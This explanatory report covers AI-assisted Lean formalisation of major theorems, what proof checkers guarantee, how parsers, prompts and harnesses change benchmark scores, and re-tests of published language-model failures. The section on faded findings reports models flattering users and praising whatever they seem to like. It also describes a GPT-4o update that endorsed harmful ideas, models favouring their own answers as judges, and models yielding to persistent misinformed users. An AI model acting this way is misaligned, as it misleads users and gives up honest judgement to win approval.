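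The finished proof uses about 29,500 intermediate theorems and runs to 13 million lines, more than five times the length of Mathlib, the main community library for Lean. It follows a published simplification of Wiles's argument, but the agents had to supply whatever the text left out, and they proved several deep theorems only in the special cases they needed. The conversion account describes the overall task well, though much of the work was ordinary mathematical reasoning.

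Kevin Buzzard, who holds a five-year grant to formalise the same theorem, said that we learn nothing about mathematics from the result, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. Mathematicians had accepted the proof for three decades, but formalising a proof of this size has only now become feasible.

### When the prose itself is wrong

The classification of finite simple groups was a harder test, because its sources contained mistakes. A group is a collection of transformations that can be combined and undone, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. The simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, and the classification sorts them into several infinite families and 26 exceptions, called sporadic groups. The original proof fills roughly 15,000 pages across more than 500 articles. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous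 Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of agents for 24 days to produce 43.1 million lines of Lean.

Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that most of the problems found in the published arguments were typing errors, mistakes in tables or missing conditions. But 34 were more substantial, and the most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. They say the finished proof takes a different route at that point, where a faithful conversion of the published argument would have failed.

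A team based mainly at Tsinghua University had meanwhile formalised four major theorems that belong to the classification, in about 994,000 lines of code. 韩 (2026) explains in the Chinese-language news report *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* why such mathematical texts are hard to formalise. Authors leave out conditions they stated earlier, or expect readers to see that two definitions are equivalent. The team's system had to reconcile conflicting definitions in two classic works. When the meaning remained unclear, it stopped and referred the question to a person.

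### What a checked proof guarantees

A proof assistant establishes a formal statement relative to the axioms and assumptions that the proof uses, as Lee (2026), in *(auto)formalization, but why*, puts it. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who work with Lean, illustrates this with a wrong version of Fermat's theorem:

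for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3: aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean still accepts it as well-formed.

People would notice this mistake, because nobody could prove the false version. The dangerous mistakes make a statement easier to prove. If someone accidentally added a condition that no numbers meet, the theorem would cover no cases, and Lean would accept a very short proof of it.

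The risk is small for Fermat's theorem, because the statement takes one line and a program confirmed that it matches the version in Mathlib, whose contents human experts check. The risk is greater for the classification. Its statement depends on around 5,600 lines of definitions, according to Xena, including those of the sporadic groups, most of which Mathlib lacks. The post's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked the definitions carefully, and thinks the proof's existence is the best evidence that they are right. The proof is good evidence that no definition leaves out a real sporadic group, since the list would then be incomplete and the theorem false, so no proof could exist. But if the theorem says only that every simple group is on the list, the proof doesn't rule out a definition that lets in too much, because that would make the theorem weaker but still true.

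A paper can also claim more than its Lean file proves. Of the 290 OpenAI theorems released in October 2026 with Lean code, around 38 came with code that didn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not said that it did. One of these papers proves a conjecture that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. A more recent case concerns the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which rules out spaces that match a four-dimensional sphere in their topology but not in their smooth structure, a stricter requirement. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that Lean accepted OpenAI's proof that one such space exists, which is enough to disprove the conjecture. OpenAI's papers also state that there are infinitely many, which the checked theorem does not cover.

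The checker is software and can have bugs. In *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (September 2026), the security company Trail of Bits describes a "proof" that relies on a bug in one of Lean's text functions. When the function was used to extract one byte at an impossibly distant position in a text, its logical definition gave an empty text, but its compiled code returned the entire text. Together, these results imply that an empty text equals a non-empty one, and any statement can be proved from that contradiction.

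The bug was outside the kernel, the small core of Lean that checks proofs, and Lean's developers fixed it within days. A standard command that lists every axiom a proof depends on would also have exposed the trick, because this proof used an extra axiom that amounts to trusting the compiler. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's theorem uses only Lean's three standard axioms, and two independent checking programs confirmed it.

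### Tool calls that a parser missed

The parser is easy to overlook, because when it fails the model appears to have done nothing. Wang and Sang (2026), in *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring*, gave models 100 programming problems and a function for running tests on their code. Each call had to have certain markers around it. The Qwen2.5-Coder models usually left them out or used others, so the parser found no calls. The researchers also searched the raw text for anything that looked like a call. As a comparison, they tested sister models, Qwen2.5-Instruct, with the same parser and problems. The table gives the number of problems out of 100:

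| Billions of parameters | 1.5 | 3 | 7 | 14 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coder: calls that the parser registered | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Coder: apparent calls in the text | 0 | 4 | 21 | 36 | 80 |
| Instruct: calls that the parser registered | 1 | 11 | 63 | 77 | 88 |

The two rows show opposite trends. The first alone would suggest that these models can't use tools and that scale doesn't help. The numbers in the second are approximate, because about one in ten of the apparent calls was probably not real and the search missed some real ones.

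The mismatch could turn a nearly perfect score into zero. On a set of simple function calls from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a common test of tool use, the 7-billion-parameter Coder model scored 0.00 with the setup that Qwen's general guidance recommends and 0.96 with one made for the model. The second setup changes both the parser and the template, which puts the request and the tool descriptions into the form the model reads, so that comparison alone doesn't prove that the parser was at fault. Replacing either one alone recovered none of 200 calls, while replacing both recovered 196.

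Wang and Sang then took the 100 answers that had scored zero and extracted the calls with a different program, without running the model again. The official grader accepted 92 of them, so the original score of zero was a measurement error.

The better setup also revealed real weaknesses. On 100 tasks that take several turns, the model now made working calls in 98 but completed only 19 of the tasks. On 115 customer-service tasks from τ-bench, the number of calls that ran rose from 0 to 636, but tasks solved rose only from 7 to 10, which could be chance.

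Training gave a similar result. When a 7-billion-parameter model practised programming with the mismatched parser, only 10 of its tool calls ran, compared with 16,844 with a matching one. Yet the two resulting models solved 430 and 427 of 542 new problems. Repairing an interface evidently doesn't guarantee a better model, though one short training run per parser doesn't show that practice with tools is useless.

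Llama-3.1-8B had a different problem with the same programming tasks. In 22 of 100 cases, it called the function it was supposed to write instead of the one that runs tests. The parser worked, and the model made the mistake. A setting that allows only valid calls eliminated these wrong calls and raised the number of solved problems from 44 to 61. An interface can therefore also prevent a model's errors, and the higher score then measures the model and the interface together.

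### When shorter answers reverse the ranking

The wording of a prompt is part of the interface too. In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, Hakim (2026) ran 31 models on 1,485 problems and found 115 on which models with at most 10 billion parameters did better than those with at least 70 billion. Hakim then tested seven models on these 115 problems again with different instructions. With the original prompts, the small models were right 84.4% of the time and the large ones 40.2%. When instructed to answer briefly, for example in under 50 words, the large models rose to 66.5%, while the small ones lost about 3 points.

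The order reversed on two of the five benchmarks. The large models went from 13.1 points behind to 7.7 points ahead in school maths, and from 27.3 behind to 15.9 ahead on science and technology questions. However, these reversals are based on only 24 problems, and brevity didn't help at all on a set of reading questions.

Hakim concludes that large models make mistakes by elaborating too much. That may be right, but the grading of the maths answers could also explain the result. The marking program looked for a number after phrases such as "answer is" or after an equals sign, so it could pick the wrong number from a long solution with many equals signs. It marked a response wrong if it found no number, and the 512-token limit could cut off a long solution before it reached the answer. A manual check of 200 random responses found that the program had read 98.5% of them correctly, but only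 about 15 of the 200 would have come from the 115 problems in question.

Hakim also chose problems on which the large models had done badly with the original prompt, so almost any new prompt might have raised their scores. This is probably not the whole explanation, since the same selection should have lowered the small models' scores by more than 3 points. The experiment shows that a ranking by size can depend on the prompt, but it is weaker evidence about why, and all the models are now old.

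### Two scores for one model

Setups still make a large difference for the newest models. ARC-AGI-3 is a test in which the player has to work out the rules of unfamiliar interactive tasks. In November 2026, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, verified a score of 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. The model scored 70.3% on the standard setup.

The perfect score shows that the model can solve every task in the test with suitable software around it, so its failures on the standard setup don't reveal a fixed limit. Anyone who uses the model with software like the standard setup should still expect those failures. The two scores alone don't show how much the adapted setup contributed. It may only have stopped losing information that the model needed, or it may have done part of the work, like the software that counted votes in the million-move Tower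 of Hanoi.

Which score is more useful depends on the question. A company building a product around one model can adapt its harness too, so the higher score is a fair guide to what the product can achieve. The lower score is more useful for judging how the model copes with unfamiliar situations, because an interface that nobody has adapted is itself unfamiliar. A comparison between two companies' models needs the same setup for both, or the best available setup for each. To explain the difference in Astra's scores, testers could swap parts of the two setups one at a time and then together, as Wang and Sang did with templates and parsers.

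## Which failures have faded and which persist

A failure can disappear when someone changes the software around a model, as Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 show, or when developers release a better model. Many experiments on letters, recall and silent reasoning used models that companies have since replaced, so the results may not hold for current ones. Two studies from November 2026 tested recent models for a wide range of failures. Queen and Zou repeated 50 published tests, while Kelly and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked models the same elementary questions several times to see how consistently they answered.

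### Fifty published findings, tested again

Queen and Zou chose 50 widely cited findings and ran each original setup on the same 20 models. The models came from eight developers and included small open-weight ones as well as the large models of leading companies. For each finding and model they computed a relative effect size:

e = effect in the new model / effect in the original paper

If e is 1, the new model shows the effect at its original strength, and if e is 0, it doesn't show the effect at all. They then fitted a trend line to these values by release date and classed the finding as expired if the line's value on 30 September 2026 was 0.2 or less.

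Fabricated citations are one failure that has largely faded. In 2023, Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, to write short literature reviews and found that 55% of the works it cited did not exist. This finding could count as expired if newer models fabricated citations at a fifth of that rate, or 11%. GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did much better than that, rarely inventing a source when Queen and Zou sent them the same prompts.

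A finding can also expire while some models still show it strongly, because the verdict depends on the line and not on each model. Suppose the four newest models have relative effects of 0, 0, 0.1 and 0.6. Their average is 0.175, which is below the threshold, but the fourth model still shows more than half of the original effect.

The verdicts were as follows:

| Verdict | Findings | Examples |
|---|---|---|
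| Expired | 22 (44%) | Miscounting letters, inventing citations, overlooking facts in the middle of a long prompt |
| Weakened | 17 (34%) | The reversal curse, two-hop questions, instructions spread over several turns, invented names of software packages |
| Persists | 8 (16%) | Mostly preferences and judgements |
| Strengthened | 3 (6%) | Uneven random numbers, models favouring their own answers when they act as judges, praise that follows the user's preference |

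Most of the failures that have faded were inabilities to answer questions with checkable answers. Developers can automatically reward correct answers to such questions during training, which may be why these failures faded first. The reversal curse and failures on two-hop questions also involve checkable answers, but they have only weakened. They depend on how a model stores facts and how many steps fit into one forward pass, and practice on individual questions doesn't directly change either.

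Whether flattery has faded depends on whether the answer can be checked. Models used to abandon correct answers when a user challenged them. That finding no longer holds, but their tendency to praise whatever the user seems to like has grown. Training can reward the right answer to a sum, but there is no right amount of praise for a poem. Training on users' approval may even make flattery worse. In *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, a Russian news report, Губайловский reports that OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in April 2025 because the model was enthusiastic about any idea, even harmful ones. The company admitted that it had relied too heavily on immediate likes and dislikes.

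Even the one of these two failures that has faded may return when users push harder. The University of Arizona's *Study*, a news release about research on seven models, reports that the models gave in when misinformed users kept arguing, and warns that one-off exchanges might not reveal this.

### What a trend over release dates can show

A release date stands for many things at once. Newer models may be larger, train on different data, use better training methods or write longer chains of thought, and a trend line cannot separate these causes. It can even fall when no type of model has improved. Suppose that small models always show an effect of 0.6 and large ones an effect of 0.1:

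| Models tested | Small | Large | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older ten | 8 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Newer ten | 2 | 8 | 0.2 |

In this invented example, the average falls to the expiry threshold only because the newer half contains more large models. Queen and Zou's panel also mixes sizes, so a falling average there doesn't mean the problem has gone away for users of small models.

Keeping the original setup can also mislead. Many current models write a chain of thought before they answer, and an old output limit may cut them off. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) gave 11 models the same prompt with a tight limit and with a generous one. Eight failed under the tight limit but gave a valid answer when they had more room. An old limit could therefore make a failure seem more persistent than it is. Raising the limit, though, may make a failure seem to have gone when the model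 avoids it only by writing out steps.

Researchers often cannot rerun a test on the original model to check that it still finds the original effect. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (2026) examined 20,575 papers that used closed models from major providers. By June 2026, 71.6% of them relied on at least one model that its provider had marked for retirement or already withdrawn, and 34.3% used at least one that was no longer available. Only 14% of mentions of closed models named an exact version. Queen and Zou report reproduction checks, but their oldest model dates from July 2024, well after the earliest findings.

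The choice of findings also matters, because developers have probably heard of widely cited failures and may have trained their models on them. Obscure failures might therefore last longer than famous ones. Rabe and colleagues found that some models that had learned the answer for "strawberry" still got small variants wrong.

Queen and Zou's main conclusion is that most of the findings no longer held, or held much less strongly, within 15 months of publication. That figure includes failures that weakened but did not disappear. Губайловский puts the average lifespan at about 16 months, but this covers only the findings that expired, and 28 of the 50 have not. According to the same report, about 60% of the weaknesses were still noticeable two years after publication. The median finding therefore lasts more than two years before it expires, even if it weakens much earlier. Models stopped overthinking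 simple arithmetic about six weeks after researchers described the problem, while a stereotyped description of Black women as resilient lasted for over three years.

Published studies of language models are often out of date by the time they appear. *When Technology Outruns Science* (Queen and Zou, 2026) found that, across 1,845 comparative studies, the median model was 15.6 months old when the study appeared online. In 2026, 68.7% of the studies evaluated models that were at least a year old. Stephen Turner, who discussed these results on his blog, gives the example of an April 2026 paper in *PLOS One* that concluded that doctoral students outperform generative AI on certain questions but had tested only GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

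### Why models pick uneven random numbers

One of the three findings that grew stronger concerns random numbers. A model asked how likely a fair ten-sided die is to show a 7 can recall that the answer is 10%. When asked to roll the die, it has to give each of ten tokens a 10% probability at the point where the number appears. A model that can write "10%" may not assign those probabilities.

Training gives a language model little reason to choose random numbers evenly. When people write down a "random" number, they tend to favour some over others, and a model learns this bias in pretraining. Later training often rewards a single right answer, which concentrates probability on one token. This helps with arithmetic but makes simulated dice rolls less even. It could explain why newer models choose less evenly than older ones, though a trend over release dates can't confirm this.

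The model also has no source of randomness except the software that samples its tokens. If that software always picks the most probable token, the model will give the same number to everyone who asks the same question.

Suppose instead that the software draws at random, and that a model gives 7 a probability of 55% and each of the other nine numbers 5%. The chance that two separate conversations produce the same number is

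0.55² + 9 × 0.05² = 0.325

With a fair ten-sided die, the probability that two answers match would be 10 × 0.1² = 0.1. The failure can be detected only from a set of answers, because any single number from 1 to 10 is acceptable and pass@1 would be 100%.

Asking for many numbers in one conversation may help with one requirement and harm another. Pavlic (2026), in *Pseudorandom Number Explorer*, separates two properties of random numbers: uniformity, which means that all values appear equally often, and independence, which means that knowing one value tells you nothing about the next. A simple rule shows that the first doesn't imply the second:

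next number = remainder of (5 × last number + 3) divided by 16

Starting from 0, this gives 3, 2, 13, 4, 7 and so on until every number from 0 to 15 has appeared once. The distribution is uniform, but odd and even numbers alternate. A model that can see its earlier answers could make a similar mistake by avoiding numbers it has already used.

Models have a related problem with longer texts. Vieira (2026), in *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models*, observes that individual answers are often good but repeated answers cluster around the same few ideas. In Vieira's method, a program draws a large pool of answers from the model and selects a set, favouring answers that are both likely and unlike each other. The weight of a pair of equally good answers with similarity s is proportional to 1 − s², so a pair with a similarity of 0.9 gets 0.19 times the weight of a pair with nothing in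 common. On school maths problems, the method produced more varied solutions at about the same pass@k.

More variety helps with brainstorming, but it doesn't make the answers random. The method gives two identical answers a weight of zero, so it would never select the same number twice, whereas ten rolls of a fair ten-sided die contain at least one repeat 99.96% of the time. For random numbers, a model should call a function that generates them.

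### Elementary questions asked repeatedly

A failure that has mostly faded may still happen occasionally, which matters to anyone who uses a model's answers unchecked. Kelly and colleagues designed *Humanity's First Exam* to measure these occasional errors. They collected failures that people had shared on social media, grouped them by the basic skill involved, and wrote new questions so that models would not have seen the answers. In one, the model must name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. Each question had to be easy to explain and solve, and a wrong answer had to look absurd coming from a model with advanced abilities.

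Humanity's First Exam contains 544 prompts in 136 families of four. Each family consists of one original question and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models and scored them on single answers and on whole families. The family version of pass^4 measures whether a model succeeds consistently across both repeated attempts and variations.

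The five best models answered 96% to 98% of single attempts correctly. On average, they succeeded consistently on 85.8% of families, with a range from 80.5% to 92.4%, the highest score being GPT-6.2 Astra's. Because a single error can make a whole family count as a failure, the 7.6% of families that Astra failed is not its error rate on individual answers.

These two kinds of score give some information about how the errors are distributed. If a family requires four right answers to each of its four prompts, a model has to be right 16 times. A model that made random errors on 3% of attempts would manage this for 0.97¹⁶, or about 61%, of families. The actual average is much higher, so errors must be concentrated in certain families. But the top five models also had a family pass@4 of 100%, meaning they solved every family at least some of the time, so they could evidently do the tasks they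 sometimes failed.

The problem was far worse in smaller models. Kelly and colleagues compared 12 frontier and "fast" models (versions that companies offer for quick, cheap answers). Their family pass@4 was between 98.5% and 100%, but their scores for consistent success ranged from 18.6% to 92.4%. A company that tried a cheap model a few times on each task could easily conclude that it was as good as an expensive one.

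Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and more reasoning helped much less with images than with text and symbols.

The exam doesn't show how often models fail at easy tasks in general, because Kelly and colleagues selected questions that had caused failures. In May and June 2026, they gave each candidate question to five models, four times each, and kept it only if at least one of the 20 answers was wrong. Even a question that every model answers correctly 99% of the time would have had an 18% chance (1 − 0.99²⁰) of passing this filter. The exam therefore mixes real weak points with questions that may have qualified through a single unlucky answer.

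*We measured Opus 5.5 for 30 days. Here's what we found* (NinjaHawk, 2026), an independent project, shows how strongly such selection can lower a score. It asked Claude Opus 5.5 each of 2,336 exam questions four times. The model got about 93% right on the first attempt, and it answered roughly 97% of the questions either correctly every time or incorrectly every time. NinjaHawk then picked 78 questions that the model sometimes missed. On these it scored 58.4% over the first ten days and 57.1% over the last ten days of the month, so the model had not measurably changed. Both 93% and 58.4% are correct measurements, but only the first is a useful guide to the model's performance on the exams as a whole.

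The selection may also have affected the ranking. Of the five models used in the filter, two were Google's, two were Anthropic's, and one, GPT-5.5, was OpenAI's. If models from the same company share weaknesses, the test will contain more questions that Gemini and Claude tend to get wrong, which would give OpenAI's newer models a small advantage. Rojas (2026) points out in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* that no Google model came first on Google DeepMind's own exam.

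The standard is also stricter than the one Kelly and colleagues used to choose tasks, which was that most people can do them. People make careless mistakes too, and someone who answers 97% of such questions correctly would not get every family right.

### An argument for a ceiling on reliability

The text or the picture fixes the answer to every question in the exam, so a perfect score is possible in principle. In *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, Majumdar (2026) argues that many other tasks have a ceiling that no model can exceed, however large.

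The argument uses entropy, written H, which measures uncertainty in bits. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss, and identifying one of eight equally likely answers takes three bits. Let X be the prompt and Y the target output. H(Y) is the uncertainty about the target before anyone sees the prompt, and H(Y|X) is what remains afterwards. The ceiling is the share of the uncertainty that the prompt removes:

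R* = [H(Y) − H(Y|X)] / H(Y)

A model computes its output from the prompt and random draws unrelated to the target. Processing a message cannot add information about something the message leaves open, so the output contains no more information about the target than the prompt does. More parameters or a different architecture cannot change this.

Majumdar divides the remaining uncertainty into two parts:

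1 − R* = δᵣ + δᵤ

The resolvable part, δᵣ, comes from information that exists but is missing from the prompt, such as the user's country or a relevant document. Retrieval, tools and better prompts can supply it. The subjective part, δᵤ, comes from matters of taste that more information can't settle. Arithmetic and formal proofs have neither part, a medical diagnosis may have only the resolvable part, and creative writing always has some of the subjective part.

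### A worked example

Suppose an assistant receives dates such as 03/04/2025 and has to write a greeting followed by the date in words. Half of its users put the day first and half put the month first. A year has 132 ambiguous dates (12 × 12 combinations, minus the 12 in which the day and month are the same). Assume these dates are equally likely. The target is the message the user would have written, and users choose between "Hello" and "Good morning" on a whim.

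Identifying one of 132 dates takes 7.04 bits. The prompt leaves two possible dates, so it removes all but one of these bits. The greeting adds another bit, about which the prompt says nothing:

| Source of uncertainty | Bits | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The date, as far as the prompt settles it | 6.04 | R* = 75.1% |
| Day first or month first | 1 | δᵣ = 12.4% |
| Choice of greeting | 1 | δᵤ = 12.4% |
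| Total | 8.04 | 100% (rounded) |

If the prompt also gives the user's country, and the country determines the order, the ceiling rises to 87.6%, and no further information will raise it higher.

The arithmetic is sound, but a ceiling of 75.1% doesn't mean that a perfect model would succeed 75.1% of the time. Without the country, it would give the right date half the time and match the whole message only a quarter of the time. R* is a share of information, and converting it into a success rate takes further assumptions. Majumdar derives a minimum failure rate from R*, which here comes to

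(8.04 − 1) / (bits in the output) − 0.751

where the bits in the output are the number of tokens times the bits needed to pick one token from the vocabulary. A message of six tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 has about 100 bits, which gives a minimum failure rate of −68%. That is no restriction at all, although even the best model fails to match three messages in four. As Majumdar notes, the formula is informative only for tasks with very uncertain outputs and little tolerance for deviations.

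### How far the assumptions hold

The size of the subjective part depends on treating one acceptable answer as the target. Most users would be content with either greeting, and if both count as correct, a model that knows the country can reach 100%. Majumdar accepts this for program code, where any version that passes the tests counts as correct, so R* is 1 even though programmers would write the code in many ways. The same reasoning should apply to poems if readers accept any good poem. The ceiling would then limit how well a model can guess which poem a particular person had in mind, which people rarely want it to do.

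Random numbers are an extreme case. When someone asks for a random number from 1 to 10, the prompt gives no information about which number a fair draw would produce, so R* is zero, even though a one-line program does the task perfectly. A good answer has to come from the right distribution, but the definition measures agreement with one particular draw.

Majumdar's theory also has difficulty with stored facts. It treats factual questions as having a resolvable gap, partly because of missing world knowledge. But the question "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?" determines its answer, so the target has no remaining uncertainty and R* is 1, even for a model that has never learned her name. Such a model needs retrieval because it doesn't know the fact, not because the prompt is ambiguous. The ambiguous date fits the theory much better, since even a model with every fact in the world could not tell which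 convention the user had followed.

Majumdar adds that writing one token at a time lowers reliability further. If a model that is still on track has a chance of at least ε of making a fatal error at each of L tokens, the chance of an acceptable text is at most

e^(−εL)

This is the objection that errors compound, and it again assumes that later text never undoes an error. That may be reasonable for a poem, where every line stays on the page, but not for a chain of thought. Majumdar also shows that the decline is slower when a checker repairs errors as the text grows.

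For evidence, Majumdar compares the best scores on benchmarks for code, mathematics, factual questions and writing. The measure of saturation is

S = exp(−g²)

where g is a scaled gap between the highest score and the fifth highest. If the top five models tie, S is 1. On most writing benchmarks, the leading models had bunched together well below the maximum score, whereas the mathematics benchmarks with strong saturation had nearly perfect top scores. This is the pattern that a ceiling would produce. But models that share a weakness also get similar scores, and so do models whose answers a grader cannot tell apart. Equal scores at one moment can't distinguish a permanent ceiling from a failure that the next generation of models will overcome.
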